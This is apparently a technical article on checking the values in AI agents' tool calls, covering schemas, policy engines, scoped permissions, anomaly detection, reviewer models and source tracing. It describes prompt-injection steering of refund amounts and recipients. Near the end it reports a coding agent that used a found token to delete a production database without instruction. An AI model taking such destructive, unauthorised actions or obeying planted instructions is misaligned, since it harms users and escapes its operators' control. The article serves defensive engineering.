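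The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence for this view, since a policy that checked each tool call barely reduced the success of attacks on individual values. Rules can still stop some of these attacks. For example, a developer who knew that refunds must match the order record could have written a rule to block the $1,074.99 refund. The old advice is enough wherever a developer can say in advance which record holds the right value and the server can read that record. For other values, such as a new payee or the hours of a guest's visit, the threat model has to cover where the value came from and what the user authorised.

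## What can schemas and fixed rules catch, and what do they let through?

A fixed rule doesn't use a model to decide, so it always gives the same answer for the same call and records. It can stop the $4,500.00 refund only if it compares the amount with something the agent didn't choose, such as the sum owed or a limit above which a person has to approve. Format checks let the refund through, but they stop many other errors and make the later comparisons reliable.

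### The order of the checks

The call reaches the server as text, which the server first parses into named fields that a program can use. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that different components can read the same tool call differently, so that a check approves one call while the tool carries out another. The server should therefore parse the call only once and run exactly the parsed call it checked. Version 4 of OWASP's verification standard had a related requirement at all three levels (*13.1.1 All application components use the same encodings and parsers*), although it concerned web addresses and files.

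Next, the server rejects any field the schema doesn't declare. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing tool parameters, allows extra fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. Suppose the agent adds `notify_customer: true` to the refund. If the server ignores the field, the agent may promise the customer an email that nobody will send. If the server passes the field on, it might trigger a feature the developer never meant to offer.

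The server then checks types, permitted values and ranges. Constrained decoding can enforce some of these constraints while the model writes, but the server still has to check them all. A good schema can also rule out contradictions. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a light switch with separate `on` and `off` parameters, both of which a model could set to true. A single parameter with two permitted values prevents this.

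Schemas and fixed rules help, but they let many errors through. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to discard candidate calls with the wrong tool name, parameter names or data types before a model made its final choice. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 29.5% to 54.6% when it had 20 tools to choose from. The method also split the tools into small groups and gave the model a second attempt, so the rules explain only part of the gain. None of the rules checked whether a parameter's value was correct.

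People and models can write some values in several ways, so the server converts each value to one canonical form before comparing it. It might remove a space after an order number or change `usd` to `USD`. Version 5.0 of OWASP's standard, in the copy that Glama hosts, requires applications to decode input only once, before any further processing. If a server decodes a file path after checking it, it may open a different path from the one it checked. The server therefore has to run its format checks on the converted value.

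The server should convert a value only if it has one possible meaning, and otherwise reject it. An American reads "4,500" as four thousand five hundred, but a German may read it as four and a half. Similarly, 03/04/2026 could mean March 4 or April 3.

The server can reliably compare the fields with each other and with its records only after that. Y-Security notes that business-logic checks usually can't run at the point of entry because they need information from another system. A US Social Security number, for example, can have the right nine-digit form but belong to someone who has died. For a refund, the server would look up the order and check that it belongs to this customer, that the currencies match, and that the amount doesn't exceed what the shop still owes.

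The server should subtract earlier refunds from the sum owed and make the comparison in the same database transaction that records the new refund. Otherwise, the server could approve two simultaneous calls against the same $45.00 owed, and the shop would pay twice.

Finally, when the server passes the values to a database or a shell (the program that runs typed commands), it should pass them as data, never as part of a command. In a parameterised query, the server sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder, such as `WHERE order_id = ?`, and supplies the order number separately, so the database can't run the number as an instruction. Similarly, a server can start another program directly with a list of arguments, instead of building a line of text for a shell to interpret.

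Input checks can't replace handling data safely when it is passed to another program. Poll (2024), in *Secure input handling*, argues that validation can be entirely the wrong remedy for an input problem, and that some input problems are really output problems. An apostrophe can end a piece of text in a database command, but a rule against apostrophes would turn away a customer named O'Brien. A parameterised query handles her name correctly. OWASP's *Input and Output Architecture* likewise calls for encoding output close to the program that will interpret it.

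Most databases accept placeholders for values but not for table or database names. The Apache Doris server described earlier would therefore have to compare `db_name` with a list of databases the caller may use.

### Tightening the refund schema

The shop's original schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000000},
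    "currency": {"type": "string"},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency", "reason"]
}
```

A tighter version limits three of the fields, explains the unit of the fourth and rejects undeclared fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000000,
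               "description": "In cents: 4500 means 45.00"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "EUR"]},
    "reason": {"enum": ["late", "damaged", "wrong_item",
                        "other", "not_stated"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern stops an agent from sending "null" as an order number, and `not_stated` gives it an accurate value to send when the customer hasn't explained why she wants a refund. Developers who use OpenAI's strict mode need to plan for missing information because they have to mark every field as required. To make a field optional, they have to let it accept a null value.

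The new schema would still accept 450,000, and the description of `amount` doesn't prevent the mistake, because the agent misread the unlabelled order record. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use a function correctly with only the information the model receives. An intern could easily misread that record too, so the shop should also label the amounts in the record.

The shop could also remove fields. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in values that their code already has. For example, if the customer has selected an order from a menu, the developer can offer a `submit_refund()` function with no parameters and let the code supply the order number, so the model can't invent one.

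The same approach works for the amount. If the shop always refunds exactly what it owes, the server can read the $45.00 from the order record, and the agent cannot request $4,500.00. But this would also prevent a partial refund, such as $20.00 in cash for a customer who has agreed to take the other $25.00 as store credit. The shop would need a separate operation for those cases.

### Policy engines

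A policy engine is a program that checks a call and its caller against written rules, then allows or refuses the call. The rules stay outside the code of the agent and the tool. AWS made such an engine generally available in March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the engine works with a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools. Security or compliance staff can therefore limit a tool's inputs without changing the agent. They can write a rule in plain English, and the service converts it into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. AWS warns that the wording has to be unambiguous.

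Suppose the shop wants a person to approve every refund above $500. In slightly simplified form, the Cedar rule for smaller refunds would be:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.currency == "USD" &&
       context.input.amount <= 50000 };
```

The limit is 50,000 because the shop counts in cents. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. The engine therefore allows a $45.00 refund, which satisfies the refund rule, but refuses a $4,500.00 refund because no rule permits it.

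Cedar can only allow or refuse a call, so the shop has to arrange the approval separately. It could give the agent a second tool that starts a workflow for large refunds and waits for a manager's decision. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list an October 2026 connector that lets agents start such workflows and supports human decisions within them. The approval works only if the manager can see both the $45.00 owed and the $4,500.00.

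The $500 limit catches this mistake only because the resulting refund is large. If the shop owed $4.00 and the agent made the same hundredfold error, it would refund $400.00 without anyone's approval. An agent could also issue ten refunds of $450.00, because each Cedar rule checks only the current request.

Checking the call against the order record would be more precise, but AWS's engine can't do that. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can use the caller's identity and the call's inputs, and neither includes the sum owed. Adding an `amount_owed` parameter wouldn't help, because the agent would fill it in and could repeat its mistake. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of attribute-based rules: if no trusted software can supply an attribute, the decision may depend on information from the model that the rule is supposed to control.

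The comparison therefore belongs in the refund tool's own code or in another program that can read the record. In September 2026, AWS added hooks to its managed agent service. These hooks run a developer's code before a tool call and can block the call. That code could presumably look up the order first.

### Permission for a particular amount

Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's permission should limit the arguments of a call, such as the recipient, file path or amount, as narrowly as possible, rather than cover a whole type of action. The server can then compare each call with what somebody authorised.

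OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, has an extension for this called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). An ordinary OAuth request names a broad scope, such as `refunds`. With the extension, a program can describe the permission it needs in a field called `authorization_details`. For the late delivery, the field might contain:

```json
[{
  "type": "refund",
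  "identifier": "10482213",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_amount": 4500
}]
```

The authorisation server decides whether to grant the request, asking a person to agree if necessary. If it grants the request, it issues a token tied to those details. When the agent presents the token with its call, the shop's server compares the order number and amount with the approved details and refuses a refund of 450,000 cents. The standard covers how programs request and carry these permissions, but the shop has to define fields like `max_amount` and enforce them itself.

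This only helps if the 4500 comes from a more reliable source than the agent. If the agent writes the request and the authorisation server grants it automatically, the agent can ask for permission to refund $4,500.00 and then do so. The shop's order system should fill in the amount from its own records. It should also limit the token to one refund, since a cap on the amount doesn't stop an agent from using the token twice.

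Signed payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases. A mandate records what a customer has authorised, and its digital signature lets others check whether anyone has changed it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has one kind of mandate for a specific basket of goods at a specific price and another that sets conditions for an agent shopping while the customer is away.

Mandates could help with the bank payment to a new payee described earlier. If the payer signs a mandate that names the payee's account, the bank can compare the agent's call with it. But the signature proves only that she approved that account number. If the agent copied the number from a forged invoice and she signed without checking it, the payment would still go to the fraudster.

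Some products cap a payment without fixing its exact amount. In August 2026, AWS added two such options to its payment service for agents. One pays a metered charge up to a maximum, and the other checks a payment against the session's budget before signing it. Either can limit a loss, but an agent can still pay the wrong amount below the cap.

The next table shows how these controls handle the four refunds from the threat model, assuming that the server subtracts earlier refunds from the sum owed and that the order system issues a permission for one refund of up to $45.00 only after the customer asks for a refund.

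| Control | Mistaken agent refunds $4,500.00 | Steered agent refunds $75.00 | Agent asked about a parcel refunds $45.00 | Looping agent refunds $45.00 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and canonical form | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Refund can't exceed the payment | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Refund can't exceed the sum still owed | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it | Stops it |
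| Human approval above $500 | Sends it to a manager | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Permission for one refund of up to $45.00 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Values passed as data | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

A shop should probably start by comparing the refund with the amount still owed, because that check stops three of the four and requires only an ordinary database lookup. The specific permission stops all four, but only because other software has already worked out what the customer asked for and how much the shop owes her.

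### When the values are right but the task is wrong

If an agent refunds $45.00 to a customer who only asked about her parcel, checking the values in the call won't catch the error, because every value is correct. Surapani and colleagues likewise note that a call can pass every type check and still violate the purpose of the task. They recommend detailed checks on arguments. For example, an email tool should distinguish recipients the user approved from those the agent inferred. Even with this check, an email to an approved recipient might contain a customer's data from a different task.

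The order of calls can matter as well. A company may allow an agent to read a confidential file and to send emails, but not to send an email based on that file. A call that was appropriate at the start of a job may be wrong later, after the user has changed her instructions. A rule that checks each call separately will miss both problems.

The review by Surapani and colleagues compares six places to put a check, from software beside the model to the service that carries out the call. A check near the model can use more information about the task, but an agent may be able to bypass it by reaching the tool another way. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but the only context available there is often the credential the caller used. The review therefore recommends checks in several places. In the shop, the software that manages the agent could limit a parcel enquiry to reading orders,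 while the refund server compares any refund with the sum owed.

Surapani and colleagues also describe proposals to tie each permission to one task and to narrow it whenever an agent passes work to another agent. These are early designs, and nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for a person to understand.

### False refusals and upkeep

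Strict rules also reject calls that a sensible clerk would allow. The shop may want to give a customer $60.00 for a $45.00 problem because it has let her down before, or to refund a Canadian customer before anyone has added CAD to the list of allowed currencies. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of access controls should measure false refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks the controls stop.

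Suppose a check that compares each refund with the sum owed wrongly rejects one legitimate refund in 1,000. At 50,000 refunds a day, it would reject about 50 legitimate refunds to stop the five value errors in the earlier example. The check may still be worthwhile, because a clerk spending five minutes on each of those 50 would need about four hours, which would cost far less than one mistake like the $4,500.00 refund.

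The approval limit could be harder to sustain. If 2% of refunds were above $500, managers would receive 1,000 requests a day. Surapani and colleagues point out that people who have to confirm too many actions start to approve them mechanically, so a manager might approve the $4,500.00 refund. The shop could reduce requests by asking only about large refunds that don't match the order record.

How the system handles a refusal also affects the cost. If the server only returns an error, the agent may guess another value that passes. A clerk should therefore handle calls that break a business rule, while the agent can retry calls with a simple formatting error.

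Developers also have to maintain the rules as the tools change. AWS recommends keeping business rules separate from tool code so that staff can update them without redeploying the tool. But a developer can then change the tool and forget to update the rule. If the refund operation switched from cents to whole dollars, the limit of 50,000 would remain a valid rule but would allow refunds of up to $50,000 instead of $500.

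AWS's documentation contains small mistakes. The stated refund limit in its Cedar guide is "$500 or less", but AWS's sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Another AWS example reads `context.amount`, although the schema page allows rules to read only `context.input`.

The engine can catch some of these mistakes by checking new rules against the tools' schemas, which should reveal a field that doesn't exist. It can also reject rules when a further analysis finds a problem. Neither check is likely to find the wrong limit, because a rule for amounts below $500 is as valid as one that includes $500. The shop can find such errors by testing refunds of $499, $500 and $501 whenever somebody changes the rule or the tool.

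## How can a system tell a wrong value from one that is only unusual?

A system can't tell a wrong value from an unusual one by the value alone. The shop owed its customer $45.00, so a refund of $4,500.00 was a mistake. But if she had returned her whole order, the right refund would have been $6,000.00, even further from what the shop usually pays. To separate the two cases, software can compare the value with past ones, ask a second model to review the call, or trace the value back to its source.

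If the server stores the correct amount, a fixed rule that looks it up is simpler and more reliable than these methods. They matter most when there is nothing to look up, such as when a bank customer pays someone for the first time.

### Comparison with past values

Anomaly detection means learning what is normal and flagging whatever departs from it. Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, applied it to the parameters of web requests and believed their system was the first designed for that purpose.

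Their system learned from the first 1,000 requests to each program on a server. Six models recorded the length of each parameter's values, their mix of characters, their structure, whether only a few different values ever occurred, which parameters appeared together, and in what order. For a new request, each model *m* gave a probability *p<sub>m</sub>*, which was close to 0 for anything rare. The system weighted the results and added them up:

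score = Σ<sub>m</sub> *w<sub>m</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>m</sub>*)

The system raised an alarm if the score for any parameter, or for the request as a whole, was more than 10% above the highest score from training. Scoring each parameter separately stopped attackers from hiding one bad value among several normal ones.

The length model used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average. If past values have an average of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ* (a measure of how widely they spread), then for a new value *x*:

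P(|*X* − *μ*| > |*x* − *μ*|) < *σ*² / (*x* − *μ*)²

The left side is the probability that a value lies further from the average than *x* does. The inequality holds for any distribution of values, but the limit it gives is usually much higher than the true probability. Kruegel and Vigna considered this an advantage because only obvious outliers would raise an alarm.

They used the formula only for text length, but it also works for amounts of money. Suppose the shop's past refunds average $60 with a standard deviation of $40. For a refund of $4,500, the bound is 40² / (4,500 − 60)², or about 0.00008, so fewer than one refund in 12,000 should be that far from the average. The table compares this with other refunds. A bound of 1 or more gives no information, so the table shows it as 1.

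| Past refunds | New refund | Is it right? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $60, deviation $40 | $4,500, by mistake | No | 0.00008 |
| Average $60, deviation $40 | $6,000, for a whole order | Yes | 0.00005 |
| Average $60, deviation $40 | $400, when the shop owes $4 | No | 0.014 |
| Average $60, deviation $40 | $75, based on a false policy | No | 1 |
| Average $3,000, deviation $1,500 | $4,500, by mistake | No | 1 |

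A rule that blocks any refund with a bound below 0.001 would stop the mistaken $4,500 refund, but it would also stop the correct $6,000 refund. It would miss the $400 refund, which contains the same hundredfold error. The business customer in the last row usually receives large refunds, so $4,500 is only one standard deviation above her average and the same mistake looks normal.

In Kruegel and Vigna's own test, the system detected all 11 attacks they inserted into a university's server log, as well as the Code Red worm. It wrongly flagged between 0.02% and 0.07% of requests at three sites. Google had the most traffic, with 4,944 false alarms a day. Nearly half of these came from odd search terms, such as long web addresses people had pasted into the search box.

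The attacks closest to value errors were the hardest to detect. Three of the 11 attacks exploited a program that failed to validate its input, and their values had a normal mix of characters and normal structure. The system detected them partly because that parameter had taken only a few values during training. A refund amount can take a million values, so a model that relies on a small set of values would not help the shop.

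Two follow-up papers discuss further weaknesses of anomaly detection. Robertson, Vigna and colleagues (2006) note in *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks* that such systems tend to produce many false alarms and explain little about what is wrong. A clerk told only that $4,500 is unusual still has to find out how much the shop owes. Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) point out in *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data* that the method needs complete training data, but people may rarely use some parts of an application, such as payments. For example, if a customer has had only two refunds, the standard deviation of those amounts isn't meaningful.

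### When the history comes from people

Kruegel and Vigna expected lengths to vary little because most parameters were either fixed-size codes or short texts that people typed into forms. An agent can break this pattern without making a mistake. Suppose clerks' entries under `reason` averaged 12 characters with a standard deviation of 4, and an agent writes "The parcel arrived six days after the promised date." That entry has 52 characters, so the bound is 4² / (52 − 12)², or 0.01. The system flags it as suspicious, although it is more informative than a clerk's "late delivery".

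Parameter order could cause the same problem. A web form sends its fields in the same order every time, so Kruegel and Vigna treated a different order as a possible sign that somebody had written the request by hand. An agent may change the order for no reason, and the order of fields in a JSON object makes no difference.

An agent's mistakes may look more normal than a person's. A clerk who mistypes an order number may drop a digit, which changes its length. A model that invents an order number will probably write eight digits, like every order number it has seen, so the length, characters and structure all match past order numbers.

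The shop could keep separate histories for clerks and agents. But a new agent has no history, and an existing agent's history may no longer apply after the provider updates the model. The history can also include earlier mistakes. If one wrong refund of $4,500 gets into a record of 1,000 refunds that average $60, the standard deviation rises from $40 to about $146. The bound for the next $4,500 refund is then about 13 times as high. Kruegel and Vigna assumed that their training data contained no attacks, and a shop that trains on its agents' calls would have to assume that those calls contained no value errors.

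### Review by a second model

A second model can read the conversation, which the statistical models don't use. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, a component of an open-source toolkit from IBM Research. Before a tool runs, SPARC receives the conversation, the tools' schemas and the proposed call. Fixed rules first check the call against the schema. One or more models then judge whether the tool suits the request, whether the conversation supports the values, and whether the agent has skipped a necessary step. Another check looks for mismatched units and formats, such as dates or currencies, and can convert them. If SPARC rejects the call, it sends the agent the problem, the evidence and a suggested correction, and the agent tries again.

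In an example from the documentation for ALTK's *SPARC* component, the user asks for an email to `team@company.com`, but the agent addresses it to `teams@company.com`. Both addresses are valid, so a system can catch the error only by comparing the agent's address with the user's request.

The developers tested SPARC on 1,500 requests from BFCL, each paired with a right call and a wrong one. It judged 88.1% of the calls correctly and took 2.5 seconds per call. FORM-3B, a small model that only gives each call a score, judged 75.4% correctly and took 25 milliseconds per call.

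SPARC had much less effect on how many tasks an agent completed. Wright and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test described above, with GPT-4o reviewing its own calls. GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 47.0% to 48.5%. The share of tasks it completed on all four attempts, a measure of consistency, rose from 26% to 30%. ALTK advertises a 15% improvement across three models. That figure matches the relative increase in GPT-4o's consistency, but its average success rate rose by only about 3% in relative terms.

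The difference may arise because the agent still has to find the right value after SPARC detects a wrong call, and it may fail the task for reasons unrelated to the values it passes. SPARC can also reject a correct call and lead the agent to change it.

*Gecko* describes a simulator that lets an agent try out its calls on imitation tools before using the real ones. The simulator includes a similar reviewer. After fixed rules check a call against the schema, a helper model looks for values that contradict a parameter's description, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. The helper caught 71% of these errors when it was GPT-4o and 63% when it was the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. It rejected none of the correct calls, probably in part because it is prompted to accept a value when in doubt.

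That prompt lists only the call and the schema as the main inputs, although the paper's description also includes the user's task. None of these would reveal the mistaken refund, because the $45.00 is in the order record, which the reviewer doesn't receive.

*Gecko* also uses a model to judge the outcome of a trial run against a checklist based on the user's request. In one set of tasks, removing this judgment reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.0% to 61.5%, while removing all the argument checks reduced it only to 70.5%. With the whole simulator, GPT-5.5's average success rate on retail and airline tasks rose from 85.5% to 87.9%. However, the simulator roughly tripled the number of tokens GPT-5-mini used on the airline tasks.

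For the shop, the greatest risk is that the reviewer repeats the agent's mistake, since models often make the same errors. A reviewer that reads the same unlabelled `4500` in the order record might also treat it as dollars and approve the call. SPARC's check on units might catch the error, but only if the model behind it identifies the number as already being in cents. A false refund policy in the customer's message could also mislead both models.

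*Gecko* offers a little evidence on this risk. GPT-4o wrote the calls in the validation test and was also the best of the three helpers at finding errors in them, so a model can notice some of its own mistakes. But it missed 29% of the errors, and the paper doesn't report whether the other helpers missed the same ones.

The shop could reduce the risk by giving the reviewer something the agent didn't have, such as an order record with labelled units. It could also check the call without a model. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a program for coding agents that replays the agent's earlier edits to work out the current state of the files. The program then checks whether the next call fits that state, without carrying out the call or using any tokens. A call to edit a nonexistent file would fail this check, however plausible the file's name looked. This works for code because the files contain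 the facts the program needs.

### How CaMeL traces a value to its source

Tracing ignores how unusual a value is and asks where it came from. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system that records the sources of every value an agent handles. Its main purpose is to stop prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes the parts. For a refund, they would work as follows:

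1. A first model, the privileged one, reads only a trusted request, such as "Settle this complaint under our refund policy". It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the plan, looks up the order. It labels each value in the result with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the customer's message and extracts her reason for wanting a refund. It has no access to tools.
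4. The interpreter stores that reason as a labelled value. An instruction hidden in the message can't reach the privileged model, so it can't change the plan.
5. Before the interpreter calls `refund`, it runs a policy, a function that receives the call with all its values and labels and either allows or denies it.

The last step matters because separating the models doesn't protect the values. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that changes a recipient's address or a file name in an otherwise correct plan. The shop's policy could require `amount` to come only from the order system and allow `reason` to come from the customer. If a false policy in the customer's message changed the amount from $45 to $75, her message would be one of the amount's sources, and the shop's policy would deny the call.

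CaMeL assumes that the user making the request is trustworthy. A shop whose agent talks to customers can't assume this, so to use CaMeL it would have to supply the trusted request itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted input.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a plan is hard to analyse before it runs, even when it is written in restricted Python, and suggests using a simpler language designed for security.

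### Rules for each field

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a newer system that gives each parameter a role. The roles include "target" for destinations such as an email recipient, "command" for anything a program will execute, and "content" for text such as the body of a message. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss, PACT lets the page supply the body of the email but not the recipient.

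PACT ranks sources from most to least trusted: fixed values that the system trusts, the user, tool results, and external material. When an agent combines two values, the new value keeps the sources of both and takes the lower trust level:

sources(*v*) = sources(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ sources(*v*<sub>2</sub>)

trust(*v*) = min(trust(*v*<sub>1</sub>), trust(*v*<sub>2</sub>))

The $75 refund combines $45 from the order record with $30 from the customer's message. If the shop classifies her message as external, the total is external too, and PACT blocks it from any field that requires a tool result. A developer can also forbid particular sources for a field, regardless of their trust level.

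The system has to keep the labels from one step to the next. Otherwise, an agent could copy an account number from a stranger's email into its notes and later treat the notes as its own. When Fan and colleagues removed this tracking in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

They also compared PACT with CaMeL and with FIDES, another system that labels information, on 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for the three models they describe as the strongest, with security percentages converted into numbers of attacks.

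| Model | Result | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed | 59.8% | 55.7% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| | Attacks stopped | 24 | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen-max | Tasks completed | 46.4% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| | Attacks stopped | 26 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Tasks completed | 46.4% | 48.5% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| | Attacks stopped | 26 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

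No attacks succeeded against CaMeL or PACT, but the agent completed fewer tasks with these defences. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as it did without a defence, and about three-quarters as many with PACT. The gain in security is hard to judge, because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without any defence.

Fan and colleagues ran all the systems themselves, including those that compete with their own. Their result for CaMeL contradicts *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, since CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct plan in advance. All three models in the table are several generations old.

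PACT's remaining problem is getting the labels right. It made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios where the researchers supplied the correct sources. When software had to work out the labels for 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time.

### Does tracing catch the mistaken refund?

That depends on how the system treats computed values. A strict check for exact values, like the one in *CAST*, would stop the refund. It would also stop a correct refund of half the sum owed, because $22.50 doesn't appear in the order record.

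CaMeL and PACT allow computed values and keep track of their sources. But if the agent wrongly multiplies the 4500 in the order record by 100, the result still comes from the order record, which is the right source for `amount`. A policy that checks only sources would let the refund through because it doesn't check whether the calculation made sense.

Wang and colleagues designed AuthorityFlow, their defence against parameter poisoning, to examine the calculation as well. It lists the facts the agent needed to calculate a value, including intermediate ones, and links each to the passage that supports it. For 450000, the agent needed to know that the shop owes 4500 and that this figure is in dollars. The record supports only the first fact, so the check would catch the mistake if its list included the hidden assumption about the unit.

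*Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines tracing with history. For each value, the agent reports the sources and whether it copied the value word for word, derived it or generated it. The system then compares the values' route with those in earlier legitimate runs. The shop might find that refund amounts nearly always come straight from the order record, which would make a derived amount worth checking. This would work even for the business customer whose refunds are often large, because the system checks an amount's origin rather than its size. The weakness is that the agent supplies the labels, so *Agent-Sentry* doesn't fully rely on them.

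No form of tracing can detect false data from a trusted source. If a faulty import had changed the sum owed in the order record from 4500 to 450000, the agent could copy the wrong sum exactly and every check on its origin would pass. Comparing the sum with past refunds would probably flag it, so each method can catch errors that the other misses.

Tracing also can't detect an unwanted call with correct values, such as the $45.00 refund to the customer who asked only about her parcel. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases from PACT's guarantees. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who gave permission to whom and of where information came from, and checking both before each call.

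Tracing is most useful for values that the server can't look up. If an agent pays a new supplier, the bank has no earlier payments to compare, and a reviewing model may find that the account number matches the invoice. A trace shows that the number came from an email attachment and not from the customer. The number may still be correct, since most people copy account numbers from invoices, but the bank now knows what to ask the customer about. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends linking the sources, the values, the tool's output and whatever uses that output in a single chain. If the payment turned out to be fraudulent, an investigator could follow that chain back to the attachment.

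### How many alarms would be false?

When errors are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5 of the shop's 50,000 daily calls contain a value error, and that a detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct calls.

- **True alarms:** 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 a day
- **False alarms:** 0.01 × 49,995 ≈ 500 a day

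At the shop, only about one alarm in 112 is real. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong calls, like the one ALTK used, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A developer who saw only the test results could easily overestimate how many of the shop's alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 correct calls.

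The next table applies published false-alarm rates to 50,000 calls a day.

| System | False-alarm rate in tests | False alarms at the shop per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kruegel and Vigna's detector | 0.02% to 0.07% | 11 to 32 |
| SPARC, according to ALTK | 8.1% or 15.7% | About 4,100 or 7,800 |
| PACT, according to Fan and colleagues | None in 267 calls | 0 to about 560 |

SPARC has two possible rates because ALTK doesn't specify whether a "positive" result means a right call or a wrong one. PACT's figure comes from a seven-day trial in which it blocked all 13 attacks and no legitimate calls. But a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1.1% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 267 calls, so the trial can't rule out hundreds of false alarms a day. Kruegel and Vigna's detector looks best here, but they tested it on attacks, and it might miss most value errors.

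A detector that raises many false alarms can still be worth using if the errors it catches are expensive enough. If a clerk needs five minutes for each alarm, 500 alarms take about 42 hours, which is more than five people's work for a day. If every value error cost the shop $4,455, like the mistaken refund, catching 4.5 of them a day would save about $20,000 and easily pay for the clerks. If the average error cost $10, it would save only $45. The clerks would also have to keep reading carefully even though more than 99% of the alarms were false.

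The shop could send only the flagged calls to a second check. On the more favourable reading of its results, SPARC catches 84% of wrong calls and wrongly flags 8% of right ones. It would cut the 500 false alarms to about 41 and the 4.5 true ones to about 3.8, so roughly one remaining alarm in 12 would be real. It would also need only about 21 minutes of processing a day instead of 35 hours. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same correct calls, such as a valid $6,000 refund, the second check removes fewer false alarms.

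## How should an API be designed so that a wrong call does little harm?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The agent did this with one call to the API of Railway, which hosted the database. The call was well-formed and included a valid token, so Railway's server executed it.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted production data. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's computer and used it to call `volumeDelete` on the storage volume that held the data, though nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway had expected people to delete things by mistake, so it gave customers who deleted a volume from its dashboard 48 hours to undo it. The API had no such protection and deleted the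 volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. It also delays deleting backups and plans to make clearer how much access each token gives. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Crane blames Railway more than the agent, which was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of a system. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which took nine seconds. In Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, he also claims that he created the token only to manage web domains and that Railway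 never warned him it could delete volumes. Railway partly agrees. The token had the broadest access available, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane said the backups had disappeared with the volume and the newest one he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere. The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived, but it doesn't show that Crane could have restored it without Railway's help. Crane accepts blame for keeping a production key on a company computer.

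News reports also quoted the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation after the call, in the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the call.

### Fewer values for the model to write

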